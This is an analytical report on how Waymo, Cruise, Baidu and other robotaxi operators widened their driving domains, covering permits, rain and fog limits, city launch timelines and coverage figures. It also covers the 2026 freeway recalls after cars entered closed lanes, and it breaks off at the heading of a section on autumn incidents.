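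That first California permit went to Waymo, which chose Mountain View, Palo Alto and three other towns around its headquarters. "We know this area well," the company explained (The Verge Today, *Waymo fully driverless car permit california dmv*, 2018). The permit covered day and night driving on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, in fog and light rain, as Automotive Fleet also reported.

These reasons are weak evidence about how well the cars could drive. A company that thought its software could handle any American city would still have wanted to start where the law allowed it, the weather was dry and the engineers knew the streets.

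### How Waymo prepared a city

*The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) describes the first steps in preparing a self-driving car for a new area. Staff drive the streets manually to record detailed data, then label the recordings with features such as the curve of the road, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users. They use the labels to work out which situations the software has to handle and what it should do in each.

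*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes the next stage, in which Waymo's cars drove themselves with a trained operator on board. Waymo removed the operator only after judging the system ready for the place and conditions in which it would drive.

An operator who takes over may prevent a crash, but the takeover also makes it impossible to observe what the software would have done. Waymo therefore simulated the next few seconds as if the operator had not taken over, using the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data. If the car's simulated path crossed someone else's, a second model estimated how that person would have reacted. Schwall and colleagues found that more than 99.9% of takeovers would have ended without contact. Waymo also saved the takeovers and tested later software on them.

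The move from Chandler to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix shows which parts of this work carried over. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, started from the situations Waymo had collected in Chandler. They kept the ones that could happen anywhere, such as a driver running a red light, and dropped those that the new domain excluded, such as roundabouts. Then they analysed data from supervised driving in the new areas to find what was missing:

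- The cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians as in Chandler. Groups of more than 20 within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco.
- Scooter and skateboard riders passing within 3 metres at more than 5 metres per second (about 11 mph) were 17 times as common.
- The new areas had 34% more street parking, and more double-parked delivery trucks.

Waymo then staged new situations on a test track, including a pedestrian breaking away from a crowd into the car's path, a scooter rider suddenly leaving a crosswalk, and someone jumping from the back of a delivery truck. It replayed the sensor recordings in simulation and compared its software with a model of a sober human driver who is always watching the road. The software had to do at least as well as the model within each group of similar situations, though not in every case. For each new driverless launch, Waymo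 also repeated about 70 situations on the track with soft mannequins, to check that the simulation didn't make the car look better than it was.

Kusano and colleagues did not weight the test situations by how often they occur on the road, so Waymo could not use a pass to predict its crash rate. Staff could count pedestrians and parked cars, but a hazard would go untested if it never appeared in the supervised miles and nobody thought of it.

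This procedure fits the local adaptation reading better than the other two. Waymo reused much of its Chandler library, but it still had to find out how the new streets differed before removing the driver. The procedure is weaker evidence about whether the software itself had to change, because testing a new city thoroughly is sensible even if the software turns out to need no changes.

### Two companies in San Francisco

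Waymo and Cruise had reasons to choose San Francisco that had little to do with easy driving. Waymo's co-chief executive called it "the city many of us at Waymo call home" in the company's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (2022). Dan Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive, pointed to more than two million miles of testing in the city, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

In a January 2022 post, Waymo (2022) described supervised tests by day and night, including in dense traffic on Masonic Avenue and among crowds and road closures on Valencia Street on a Saturday night. Hundreds of people were already riding with an operator on board. Employees began taking driverless rides in March. The public followed late in the year, at first in a smaller area than employees could use, as Waymo (2022) announced in December.

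San Francisco's streets were more crowded than Chandler's, but Waymo's cars drove more slowly there. Kusano and colleagues list a maximum speed limit of 30 mph for the San Francisco and downtown Phoenix services, compared with 45 mph in the suburbs. The new domain added light-rail crossings but left out tunnels, roundabouts, freeways and parking lots in dense areas. Because the new service was harder in some ways and easier in others, Waymo's suburban record could not simply count as evidence for it.

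Cruise took the driver out of paid rides first, in a much narrower domain. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services, let it run up to 30 cars on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) records that Cruise also excluded the dense downtown core, railway crossings and lanes with light rail. The California DMV had approved driving in light rain and light fog. When it announced the permit, the CPUC ruled out heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow.

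The CPUC treated these limits as part of what made the service safe enough to approve. It wrote that the safety risks "are limited by the facts of Cruise's ODD" (operational design domain) and by Cruise's own procedures, but warned that those procedures might not be enough if the service grew.

The two companies are useful to compare because they faced the same regulators in the same city. In February 2022 both got permission to charge for rides with a safety driver. CPUC limited Cruise to nights and 30 mph, while Waymo could drive at any hour and on roads up to 65 mph. Each permit followed the domain that the company had declared, so the law doesn't explain the difference. Waymo declared a larger domain but waited longer to remove the driver. It got permission to charge for driverless rides in August 2023, 14 months after Cruise. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) allowed these rides at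 all hours throughout San Francisco and part of San Mateo County, on roads up to 65 mph, and in rain and fog.

### Rain and fog

At first, Waymo's human safety drivers took over in the rain. Motor Authority's *Rain reportedly confuses Waymo self driving cars* quotes an early Chandler customer who ordered a ride in a rainstorm and found the safety driver steering the car manually. Under its 2019 policy, Waymo designed its cars to detect dangerous weather and stop safely until it improved (Waymo, 2019).

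Heavy rain adds noise to the sensors' readings, and wet roads change how the car handles. Waymo sent cars to Florida in August 2019 to test them in both conditions. *Rain Testing in the Sunshine State* (Waymo, 2019) adds that the company had already tested in snowy Michigan, rainy Washington state and foggy San Francisco. Marcus's impression that Waymo had never tested in bad weather was wrong, at least for cars with a human on board.

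The driverless service changed much more slowly. KRDO reported that rain and the puddles it left could confuse the cars enough for Waymo to bring back the human driver. JJRicks (2021), a frequent passenger who filmed his trips, wrote that safety drivers returned when the weather looked doubtful. More than two years earlier, Waymo had said that its cars could safely handle fog and light rain. In February 2022, neither company could carry paying passengers in heavy rain or heavy fog in San Francisco, even with a safety driver on board.

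Fog was a particular problem there, because clouds or fog appear in about a third of the city's forecasts, according to Waymo's *A fog blog* (2021). In 2022 the company used its cars as moving weather stations to map the fog street by street, and it said the map helped inform its operations (Waymo, 2022). The map could help an operator predict where its cars would meet fog, but the software still had to be able to drive in it.

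By August 2023, Waymo was advertising driverless trips "rain or shine". Waymo (2023) also reported that its fleet had been available 99.4% of the time through the previous winter's record rain in California, and that new software could handle heavier fog. The 99.4% figure may include time when the cars had people in the driver's seats. An observer's blog post, *How Cruise vehicles return to the garage autonomously in heavy rain*, says that Waymo put operators in all its cars whenever the forecast included rain. The post must describe the winter of 2022–23, because that was the only winter in which Cruise sold driverless rides in the city.

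Routine driverless service in rain therefore probably began in 2023, about four years after the Florida tests. The delay counts against the simplest version of the competence reading, because Waymo kept a human in the car even after regulators had allowed driverless trips in light rain. Waymo did eventually lift the restriction, which counts against the avoidance reading.

### Los Angeles and Wuhan

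Waymo's next large expansion was to Los Angeles, another mostly dry city. In January 2024 the company asked to extend its paid driverless service to parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula, and the CPUC approved the request on 1 March (CPUC, 2024). Waymo began carrying members of the public that month in about 63 square miles between Santa Monica and downtown. In June it dropped its San Francisco waiting list, after nearly 300,000 people had signed up, according to Axios' *Waymo opens driverless car services to anyone in San Francisco* (2024).

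Baidu, the Chinese search company, also started small. In August 2022 it announced that it had permits to charge for rides with no staff in the car in Wuhan and Chongqing, the first Chinese cities to allow this. In Wuhan it began with five cars in 13 square kilometres (5 square miles) of an economic development zone, from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. By March 2024 the service ran 24 hours a day in parts of the city.

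Cruise started at night, when the streets were emptier but dark, while Baidu started by day, in more traffic. Neither choice is obviously easier, and a restriction that seems to avoid hard conditions may replace one kind of difficulty with another.

### What the services left out, and for how long

| Service | Left out at first | When this changed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix suburbs (2020) | Heavy rain | Driverless rides in rain by August 2023 |
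| Waymo, Phoenix suburbs (2020) | Freeways | Open to the public only after 2024 |
| Waymo, San Francisco (2022) | Heavy rain and heavy fog | Paid driverless permit included rain and fog from August 2023 |
| Waymo, San Francisco (2022) | Roads above 30 mph | Permit already allowed 65 mph; the service reached faster roads later |
| Waymo, San Francisco (2022) | Parking lots in dense areas | Within the permitted conditions by August 2026 |
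| Cruise, San Francisco (2022) | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. | August 2023 |
| Cruise, San Francisco (2022) | Downtown core and other districts | August 2023 |
| Cruise, San Francisco (2022) | Roads above 30 mph | Limit rose to 35 mph in August 2023 |
| Cruise, San Francisco (2022) | Lanes with light rail | Probably August 2023, when the permit became citywide |
| Cruise, San Francisco (2022) | Heavy rain, fog and smoke; hail, sleet, snow | Not part of the expansion that Cruise requested in December 2022 and CPUC approved in August 2023 |
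| Baidu, Wuhan (2022) | 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. | Round-the-clock service in parts of the city by March 2024 |

The companies lifted most of these restrictions separately, over several years. Electrek (2026) lists parking lots and rail crossings among the conditions that California has since approved for Waymo. Local adaptation would produce this gradual pattern, but a company whose cars were ready for everything might also add conditions one at a time if regulators or its own safety staff wanted evidence on each.

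### What Cruise's permit did not guarantee

On 10 August 2023, CPUC let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Cruise had reported five collisions under its earlier permit, none with injuries, and CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) called the company's safety record good. City officials objected that Cruise's cars had blocked buses and fire engines. CPUC shared some of their concerns, but its rules set no performance threshold for companies and left it to the California DMV to decide whether the cars could drive safely.

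On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were not safe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information. Under CPUC rules, the suspension also automatically halted the paid service.

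The crash happened on an ordinary city street inside the domain. Cruise could choose the streets, hours and weather its cars drove in, but it could not control other drivers. The car dragged the pedestrian during a type of fallback manoeuvre meant to reduce risk when something goes wrong. A permit and a well-chosen domain limit the situations a car is likely to meet, but they can't guarantee that it will interpret those situations correctly.

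### What an exclusion can show

Permits and launch announcements are good evidence of what a company declined to offer, but a permit alone can overstate or understate the company's service. In November 2022, the CPUC allowed Waymo's driverless cars on San Francisco roads up to 65 mph, but the service Kusano and colleagues described the next month kept to 30 mph. While Cruise's paid permit still confined it to certain streets at night, a separate permit allowed unpaid driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. Someone who read only the paid permit would have thought Cruise was avoiding daytime traffic.

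These documents can't show whether a car would have failed in the conditions its operator excluded. Cruise didn't carry passengers in heavy rain, but the observer's blog post describes its empty cars driving themselves back to the garage in it. The cars evidently had some ability to drive in those conditions, though a few trips don't show that they were reliable enough for passengers. In other cases, there is separate evidence of a weakness. The Chandler customer who met a human driver in the rain also described a Waymo car getting stuck among pedestrians in a crowded Costco parking lot, and Waymo later excluded parking lots in dense areas from its driverless domain.

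Waymo's simulations of takeovers come closer to answering the question, because they estimate what the software would have done without the human. But Schwall and colleagues applied them only to driving inside the Phoenix domain. Their data don't include the supervised miles in Florida, where takeovers could have shown how the software handled the heavy rain that Waymo was excluding.

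## How quickly new cities have been added since 2025

At the end of 2024, Waymo offered public rides in three metropolitan areas: Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. It added Austin and Atlanta in 2025, then ten more areas by mid-September 2026. Expansion may have sped up because the system generalizes well, so that each new city needs less work than the last, or simply because Waymo had acquired more cars, money and practice.

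### The dates

Waymo opens a city in stages. Its cars first drive with an "autonomous specialist", a trained person behind the wheel who can take over. Then the specialist gets out, and only employees ride. Next, Waymo invites some members of the public who have signed up, and finally anyone can book.

Most of the later dates below come from Waymo's own posts. Waymo announced the openings in Nashville, Dallas and Houston one at a time, and opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa together on 14 October (Waymo, 2026). In November 2025, Waymo announced in *Safe, Routine, Ready* that driverless cars would start in Miami that day and in four other cities within weeks. The arrival date for Denver comes from *No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026), and the date driverless testing started in Detroit comes from *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026).

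"By" means the stage began on or before that date. A dash means the stage had not begun by November 2026 or has no separate date.

| Area | With a specialist | Driverless, no public riders | Invited riders | Open to all | Months from driverless to open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | By 2017 | Nov 2017 | Summer 2019 | 8 Oct 2020 | 35 |
| San Francisco | By 2021 | Mar 2022 | Late 2022 | 25 June 2024 | 27 |
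| Los Angeles | By Mar 2024 | By Mar 2024 | Mar 2024 | 12 Nov 2024 | At least 8 |
| Austin | By Mar 2025 | By Mar 2025 | — | 4 Mar 2025 | — |
| Atlanta | By June 2025 | By June 2025 | — | 24 June 2025 | — |
| Miami | By Nov 2025 | Nov 2025 | Early 2026 | 15 Apr 2026 | 5 |
| Orlando | By late 2025 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 | 15 Apr 2026 | About 4 |
| Nashville | By Apr 2026 | By Apr 2026 | Apr 2026 | 25 June 2026 | At least 2 |
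| Dallas | By late 2025 | Late 2025 | Feb 2026 | 4 Aug 2026 | About 8 |
| Houston | By late 2025 | Late 2025 | Feb 2026 | 20 Aug 2026 | About 8 |
| San Antonio | By late 2025 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 | About 10 |
| San Diego | By July 2026 | Summer 2026 | 1 Sept 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 | Just over 3 at most |
| Tampa | By July 2026 | Summer 2026 | 1 Sept 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 | Just over 3 at most |
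| Denver | Sept 2025 | Summer 2026 | 1 Sept 2026 | — | — |
| Las Vegas | By July 2026 | Summer 2026 | 14 Sept 2026 | — | — |
| Detroit | By Oct 2026 | Oct 2026 | — | — | — |
| Tokyo | Apr 2025 | — | — | — | — |
| London | By Oct 2026 | — | — | — | — |

On 8 July 2026, Waymo still had specialists in every car in San Diego and Tampa. Fourteen weeks later, anyone could book a driverless ride in either city. The same steps took Waymo 27 months in San Francisco and 35 in Phoenix, at least eight times as long.

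Smaller starting areas don't explain the difference. Waymo's first public service in the Phoenix suburbs covered about 50 square miles, and in November 2026 the services in Tampa, Dallas and Houston covered between 45 and 50. But the new services do start with gaps. Dallas opened to everyone without freeways or the terminals at Love Field airport, and Las Vegas began with the area around the Strip (Chen, 2026, *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*).

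Waymo saved much of the time by shortening the invitation stage, which lasted about a year and a half in San Francisco and six weeks in San Diego and Tampa. A waiting list mainly rations rides when there are more riders than cars. Waymo could have shortened it by building more cars, even if the software had stopped improving in 2022.

The time from a company's arrival in a city to its first driverless trip there is better evidence about generalization, because this is when staff find out what the software gets wrong in a new place, but the dates are much less complete. In Denver, the best documented case, Waymo was still some weeks away from driverless rides ten months after it arrived. That isn't obviously fast for software that was already driving in about ten other cities, although Waymo may have wanted to spend a winter there before deciding.

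### Thirteen, fourteen, fifteen or sixteen cities

Articles from autumn 2026 give different totals for Waymo, mostly because they count different things. On 1 September, the company counted 14 cities, including the three where it had just begun inviting riders. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, used the same number. Las Vegas became the 15th two weeks later. That day, Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, counted 16 metropolitan areas, possibly by splitting the San Francisco Bay Area in two.

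In November 2026, Waymo was carrying members of the public in 15 metropolitan areas, and anyone could book in 13 of them. Denver and Las Vegas still had waiting lists, although KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas* described the Las Vegas rides as for the general public. The count of 13 drops to 11 without Austin and Atlanta, where riders book through Uber's app instead of Waymo's.

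Waymo has also blurred this distinction. In July it said that anyone could download an app and hail a car in more than ten cities. Going by the dates of its own announcements, only eight were open to everyone at the time, and the others still limited rides to people on a list.

By mid-September, Waymo had added ten cities in 2026, twice as many as it had promised when Rodney Brooks made his count in January. But his prediction that robotaxis won't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 still looks fairly likely to hold. Brooks counts municipalities rather than metropolitan areas, which helps Waymo because its Phoenix service alone reaches Mesa, Chandler, Gilbert and Scottsdale, but Waymo's 15 services still reach only about 20 of the 100.

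### Permission runs far ahead of service

A permit map is a poor guide to where people can get a ride, as California shows. On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger driverless area for Waymo. The CPUC's approval in August 2026 then allowed the company to charge for driverless rides in all nine counties of the San Francisco Bay Area, in Sacramento and Yolo counties, and in Southern California from Thousand Oaks to the Mexican border and as far east as Interstate 15.

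The northern part of that territory is roughly 9,000 square miles. In autumn 2026, Waymo's Bay Area service covered 348 of them, or about 4%. Waymo had a permit for Sacramento and had announced service there, but had not started it.

The permits also took longer to get. California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates for each of Waymo's expansions in the state:

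| DMV approval | Waymo's request to the CPUC | CPUC approval | Days from DMV to CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Jan 2024 | 19 Jan 2024 | 1 Mar 2024 | 50 |
| 17 Mar 2025 | 26 Mar 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 63 |
| 21 Nov 2025 | 28 Jan 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | 266 |

Waymo caused some of the delay in the last row by taking more than two months to file its request. The CPUC's review then took 198 days. In May 2026 its staff asked Waymo how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and looked after riders during major disruptions. Neither question was about driving ability. San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, that taxi drivers would lose business, and that cities should have a say. CPUC staff ruled all of these objections out of scope.

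Waymo invited its first San Diego riders 18 days after its permit was approved, so the approval probably determined that date. The DMV had already cleared driverless cars for San Diego's roads in November 2025, but Waymo kept specialists in them until at least the following July. Waymo may have needed those months to prepare the software, or it may have seen no point in removing the specialists before it could charge for rides.

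### How much of the country this covers

Waymo's 15 service areas covered about 1,900 square miles and 11.4 million residents in late 2026, up from 218 square miles and 1.65 million people in February 2024. Part of that growth came from expanding existing services. In one week of October 2026, the company added nearly 250 square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That is about the combined area of its services in Denver, Tampa, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston.

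About 3.3% of Americans live where they could hail a Waymo, on roughly 0.05% of the country's land. American cities have roughly 10 to 20 miles of street per square mile, which would put 19,000 to 38,000 miles of road inside the boundaries. That is between 0.5% and 0.9% of the country's approximately 4.2 million miles of public road. This rough estimate is on the high side because the cars don't use every street inside a boundary.

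These shares can go into the earlier risk equation. Suppose the system has 0.2 times human risk where it operates, and that the share of the nation's driving done there matches the share of population. Then to be as safe as people across the whole country, it would need

$$r_{\text{out}} < \frac{1 - 0.033 \times 0.2}{0.967} \approx 1.03$$

So the system's risk elsewhere could be at most 3% above a human's. Adding ten cities in a year has hardly changed this limit, and tripling the population Waymo serves would only raise it to about 9%. Whether Waymo's software drives well in general depends almost entirely on how it would perform where Waymo has no service.

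Most of those places are rural or thinly settled, and companies have a good commercial reason to leave them out. Waymo's service areas hold about 6,000 people per square mile, while the United States as a whole has about 100. If people everywhere requested rides equally often, requests would be 60 times as sparse at the national average density. The distance from a free car to the nearest request grows with the square root of that sparsity, so a one-mile drive to a pickup would become nearly eight miles. Even in cities, Waymo's cars drove 44% of their miles empty, according to Californian records from 2025. Each car costs more than $100,000 by outside estimates, and it also needs a depot, chargers, cleaners and a reliable data link to remote staff.

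A taxi company with human drivers would also avoid a county of scattered farms, for some of the same reasons, so the lack of rural robotaxis is poor evidence for the avoidance reading. It also leaves the competence reading untested on gravel roads, unlit two-lane highways and farm traffic.

### Other companies

City counts are also a poor measure of other companies' progress. WeRide, a Chinese company, has put autonomous vehicles in more than 60 cities in 13 countries, roughly four times Waymo's total, but that figure covers all its vehicles, not only driverless taxis. It has driverless permits in at most nine of those countries. Pony.ai, another Chinese company, had driverless services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen by the end of 2025. Baidu took 19 months to go from office-hours service in one district of Wuhan to round-the-clock service in parts of the city, about as long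 as Waymo's invitation stage in San Francisco.

Las Vegas allows a fairer comparison because several companies have operated there under the same law and weather. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, began carrying the public there in 2025, eleven years after it was founded. Hyundai-backed Motional launched its first commercial driverless service there in December 2026, through Uber (Focal News, *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, 2026). Las Vegas was Waymo's fifteenth city, and the company went from having specialists in every car to carrying paying passengers there in under ten weeks.

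Permissive law and dry roads were available to all three companies, so they can't fully explain Waymo's speed. Something specific to Waymo must also matter. It could be better software, but it could also be a bigger fleet and a staff that had done the job fourteen times before.

### What else could have made Waymo faster

Waymo attributes the pace of its expansion to both its software and what it calls an operational playbook. It says it has a "generalizable Driver" and that removing the human has become routine. In each new city, the company says it compares the car's performance with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities, and refines the AI where needed. It says these local adjustments are "becoming fewer with every city".

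This describes local adaptation that shrinks over time. If the description is right, the competence reading becomes more accurate with each launch. But Waymo has not published how many adjustments each city needed or how large they were. Opening dates are a poor substitute for that data because at least four other things changed over the same years.

Waymo had far more cars. Its fleet grew from about 3,000 in March 2026 to 3,871 in June, or roughly 67 a week. At that rate it could supply a fleet of 100, the size it eventually plans for Tokyo, about every ten days. It also had more money after raising $16 billion in February 2026. With enough staff, a company can prepare five cities at once, so it can add cities quickly even if each one takes as long as before.

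The staff also had more practice at opening in a new city, which involves finding a depot, training the fire department, negotiating with the airport and teaching local partners to run the fleet. These jobs get quicker with repetition, regardless of what the software can do.

The order in which cities were added depended partly on where driverless service was legal. Texas, Florida, Georgia, Tennessee and Nevada all allowed it, and ten of the twelve areas added since 2025 are in those states. Waymo's permits to test in New York City expired in March 2026, and its testing there ended.

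The order in which cities were added is the hardest of these to correct for. Of the 15 metropolitan areas, only Denver has long snowy winters. Most of the others have mild winters, wide roads, and grids or suburbs much like those where Waymo had already driven. Launches in places like these would go smoothly even on the avoidance reading, and expansion would stall only later.

The effects of legal access and climate are also hard to separate. New York and Boston have both snow and politicians who oppose robotaxis, so a long delay there would not show which one caused it.

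### Comparisons that separate the causes

The five cities that Waymo announced together in November 2025 suggest how much pace can vary for reasons other than better software. The cars went driverless in these cities within weeks of each other, and the whole fleet received regular software releases. Orlando opened to everyone about four months later and San Antonio after about ten, perhaps because of differences in local conditions, demand or the supply of cars. A twofold speed-up between an old launch and a new one would therefore be weak evidence of better software. An eightfold speed-up would be harder to attribute to local differences, but more cars and staff could still explain it.

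Denver provides only limited evidence about the effect of climate. Waymo invited its first riders there on the same day as in San Diego and Tampa. Six weeks later it opened the two warm cities to everyone but kept Denver's waiting list. Snow may explain the difference, since Waymo does not allow driverless driving when snow or ice is widespread, but it also kept the waiting list in Las Vegas, a desert city. Detroit should be more informative, because driverless testing began there in October, just before winter.

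In Tokyo, cars keep to the left and the streets are much narrower than in the United States, as Herger (2026) points out in *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027*. Waymo and its partners, the taxi app GO and the taxi company Nihon Kotsu, began trials in seven wards in April 2025. Seventeen months later, the cars still had drivers on board, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*. In Denver, the specialists on board had left, or were about to, after ten or eleven months.

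This is some evidence that unfamiliar streets need more work, which counts against the strong form of the competence reading. But Tokyo was also Waymo's first site abroad, with new regulators, a new language and partners who had never run a driverless fleet, and any of these could have added six months.

London also has left-hand traffic, but so far it mostly shows how hard it is to tell legal delays from technical ones. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits that allow trials without a driver. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported that by September no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the process. In September, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a licensed driver in the seat. Popa says the driver is there for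 legal rather than technical reasons.

That is true of the licence, but Wayve and Uber chose which licence to use. A company confident in its cars might have chosen the older route because it was quicker, but so might one that still needed the driver. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) describes overtaking a test car that had stopped in a one-way street, apparently because it could not determine whether a car being parked was in its way. Wolmar is a long-standing sceptic and this is one incident, but a permit would not fix that kind of hesitation.

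Waymo's next foreign cities could show whether launches abroad take long because of left-hand traffic or because of the other difficulties of working in a new country. It aims to open in 2027 in Madrid and Munich, where traffic keeps to the right but the law, signs and language are all new. Singapore, with left-hand traffic, is due in 2028. If Madrid and Munich need specialists for about as long as Tokyo did, the other difficulties are probably the cause. If they go driverless much sooner, and Singapore and London do not, left-hand traffic is the more likely cause.

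The most direct test of generalization would be for Waymo to freeze one version of its software, drive it under supervision in several new cities, and publish its mistakes per thousand miles in each before any local fixes. Larger fleets, faster permits and better depots can bring a launch date forward, but they wouldn't lower this mistake rate.

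## Freeways and what the recall filings show about adding a road type

Adding freeways in a city Waymo already serves is a cleaner test of generalization than adding a new city. When Waymo began taking passengers onto the freeways around Phoenix in November 2025, it already had cars, depots, staff and five years of public driverless service there. The law, the weather and the local drivers stayed the same, so the most likely cause of any new kind of failure was the road type. Within a year, Waymo had twice stopped freeway rides because its cars kept driving into lanes that road crews had closed.

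### What changes at speed

Most freeway miles are easier than city miles, because there are no pedestrians, traffic lights or left turns across traffic. The difficulty is that speed leaves little time to deal with the occasional surprise. Suppose a car travels at speed $v$, takes a time $t$ to react, and then slows at a steady rate $a$. It stops after a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The second term grows with the square of the speed. The distances below assume a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² on a wet one.

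| Speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph, Waymo's 2022 limit in San Francisco | 25 m | 37 m |
| 45 mph, its 2020 limit in the Phoenix suburbs | 51 m | 78 m |
| 65 mph, a common freeway limit | 99 m | 155 m |

To stop before the first cone of a closed lane, a car at 65 mph has to recognise the closure from about four times as far away as a car at 30 mph. At 99 metres, a 70-centimetre cone looks about as tall as a 5-millimetre mark at arm's length.

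Speed also makes the usual fallbacks less useful. If remote staff take ten seconds to answer a question, a car at 65 mph travels 290 metres in that time. It can't safely stop in its lane to wait, because a car hitting it from behind at 65 mph would have 4.7 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 30 mph. There may also be no shoulder to pull onto, or roadworks may occupy it.

A lane closure combines these problems. Crews often close a lane or ramp for a single night, while the car's stored map still shows it as open and the painted lines still lead into it. The system has to follow a sign or a row of cones instead of the map and the lines, and do so early enough to change lanes smoothly.

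### Seven years from permission to passengers

California had let Waymo test driverless cars on roads up to 65 mph since October 2018, and allowed driverless passenger trips on such roads in San Francisco from November 2022. Waymo didn't offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025. The delay resembles the one over rain and suggests that Waymo's own engineers thought the cars weren't ready.

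Before the opening, Waymo had driven millions of freeway miles in the Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco areas, according to Electrek's *Waymo expands service map and adds freeway access* (2025). That figure doesn't separate driverless miles from supervised ones. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, called driverless freeway driving "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master".

Passengers in the three areas could now take much longer trips. Police1, a news site for police officers, cites a 45-mile ride down US 101 from San Francisco's City Hall to San Jose's airport. Waymo later added freeway service in Miami and Austin. These five areas were among Waymo's 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

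### The spring: ramps in Phoenix, cones in the Bay Area

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and describe the remedy. Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so a recall usually means updating their software rather than taking them to a dealer. Its filings are useful because, unlike permits and launch dates, they give the company's own account of what the cars did wrong.

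The dates through June in this table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on 2 July. Later dates come from press accounts, some of which quote a second filing, 26E086.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives past ramp-closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more do the same |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has put operational measures in place |
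| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 16–29 June | New software reaches every car capable of driverless operation |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations |
| Late July | Passengers return to freeways, starting in Phoenix |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight cars enter closed freeway lanes |
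| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce the problem |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California DMV bars driverless Waymos from the state's freeways |
| By 17 November | Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files the second recall |

The Phoenix cars missed signs at ramps whose closures the road agency had planned in advance. In principle, Waymo could have marked those ramps as closed on the map before the cars left the depot. Its first response was roughly similar. The company told NHTSA that it restricted freeway driving until it had improved its "awareness and response to freeway closures".

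The Bay Area cars made a different mistake a month later. They crossed from an open lane, between cones, into the closed lane beside it. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quotes a passenger who wrote the next day that he had felt "utterly helpless" as his car "blasted through cones", swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police.

Waymo told NHTSA that the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. In the second case, the system may have detected the closure but treated the closed lane as safer than, say, braking hard in front of a truck. Engineers could correct a badly set priority once for the whole fleet, but closures come in many layouts, and a car that recognises one may miss another. Waymo didn't say how many of the thirteen cars had each fault.

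The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, which were all the cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human. Waymo put the share with the defect at 100% because any of these cars might have driven into roadworks, even if most never had. Waymo left out cars that couldn't drive on freeways without a human, so it evidently regarded the problem as specific to freeways.

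The failure is informative about generalization because the cars had experience with both roadworks and freeways. Waymo's cars had met cones and roadworks on city streets for years and had driven millions of miles on freeways, but they handled roadworks on freeways badly.

When NHTSA received the first version of the filing in June, Waymo described the remedy only as better software and "additional operational protocols". The July version is more specific:

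- The software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them more weight against other hazards.
- The car slows down if it detects that it may be inside a construction zone, and it responds better to emergency vehicles there.
- Staff identify planned closures better in advance and reduce the chance that a car will enter one.
- Remote staff can do more to help a car that has entered a zone.

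Only the first item improves the car's own ability to stay out of a closed lane. Slowing down and calling for help limit the damage after the car has entered one, which suggests that Waymo expected some entries to continue. Identifying closures in advance keeps the car away from them. This is a sensible precaution, but entries could then become rarer even if the cars got no better at reading cones.

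Waymo resumed some freeway operations on 25 June, but KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) and Barmann both report that passengers returned in late July. So the pause that began on 19 May lasted about ten weeks for riders.

### The autumn: the same problem after the fix

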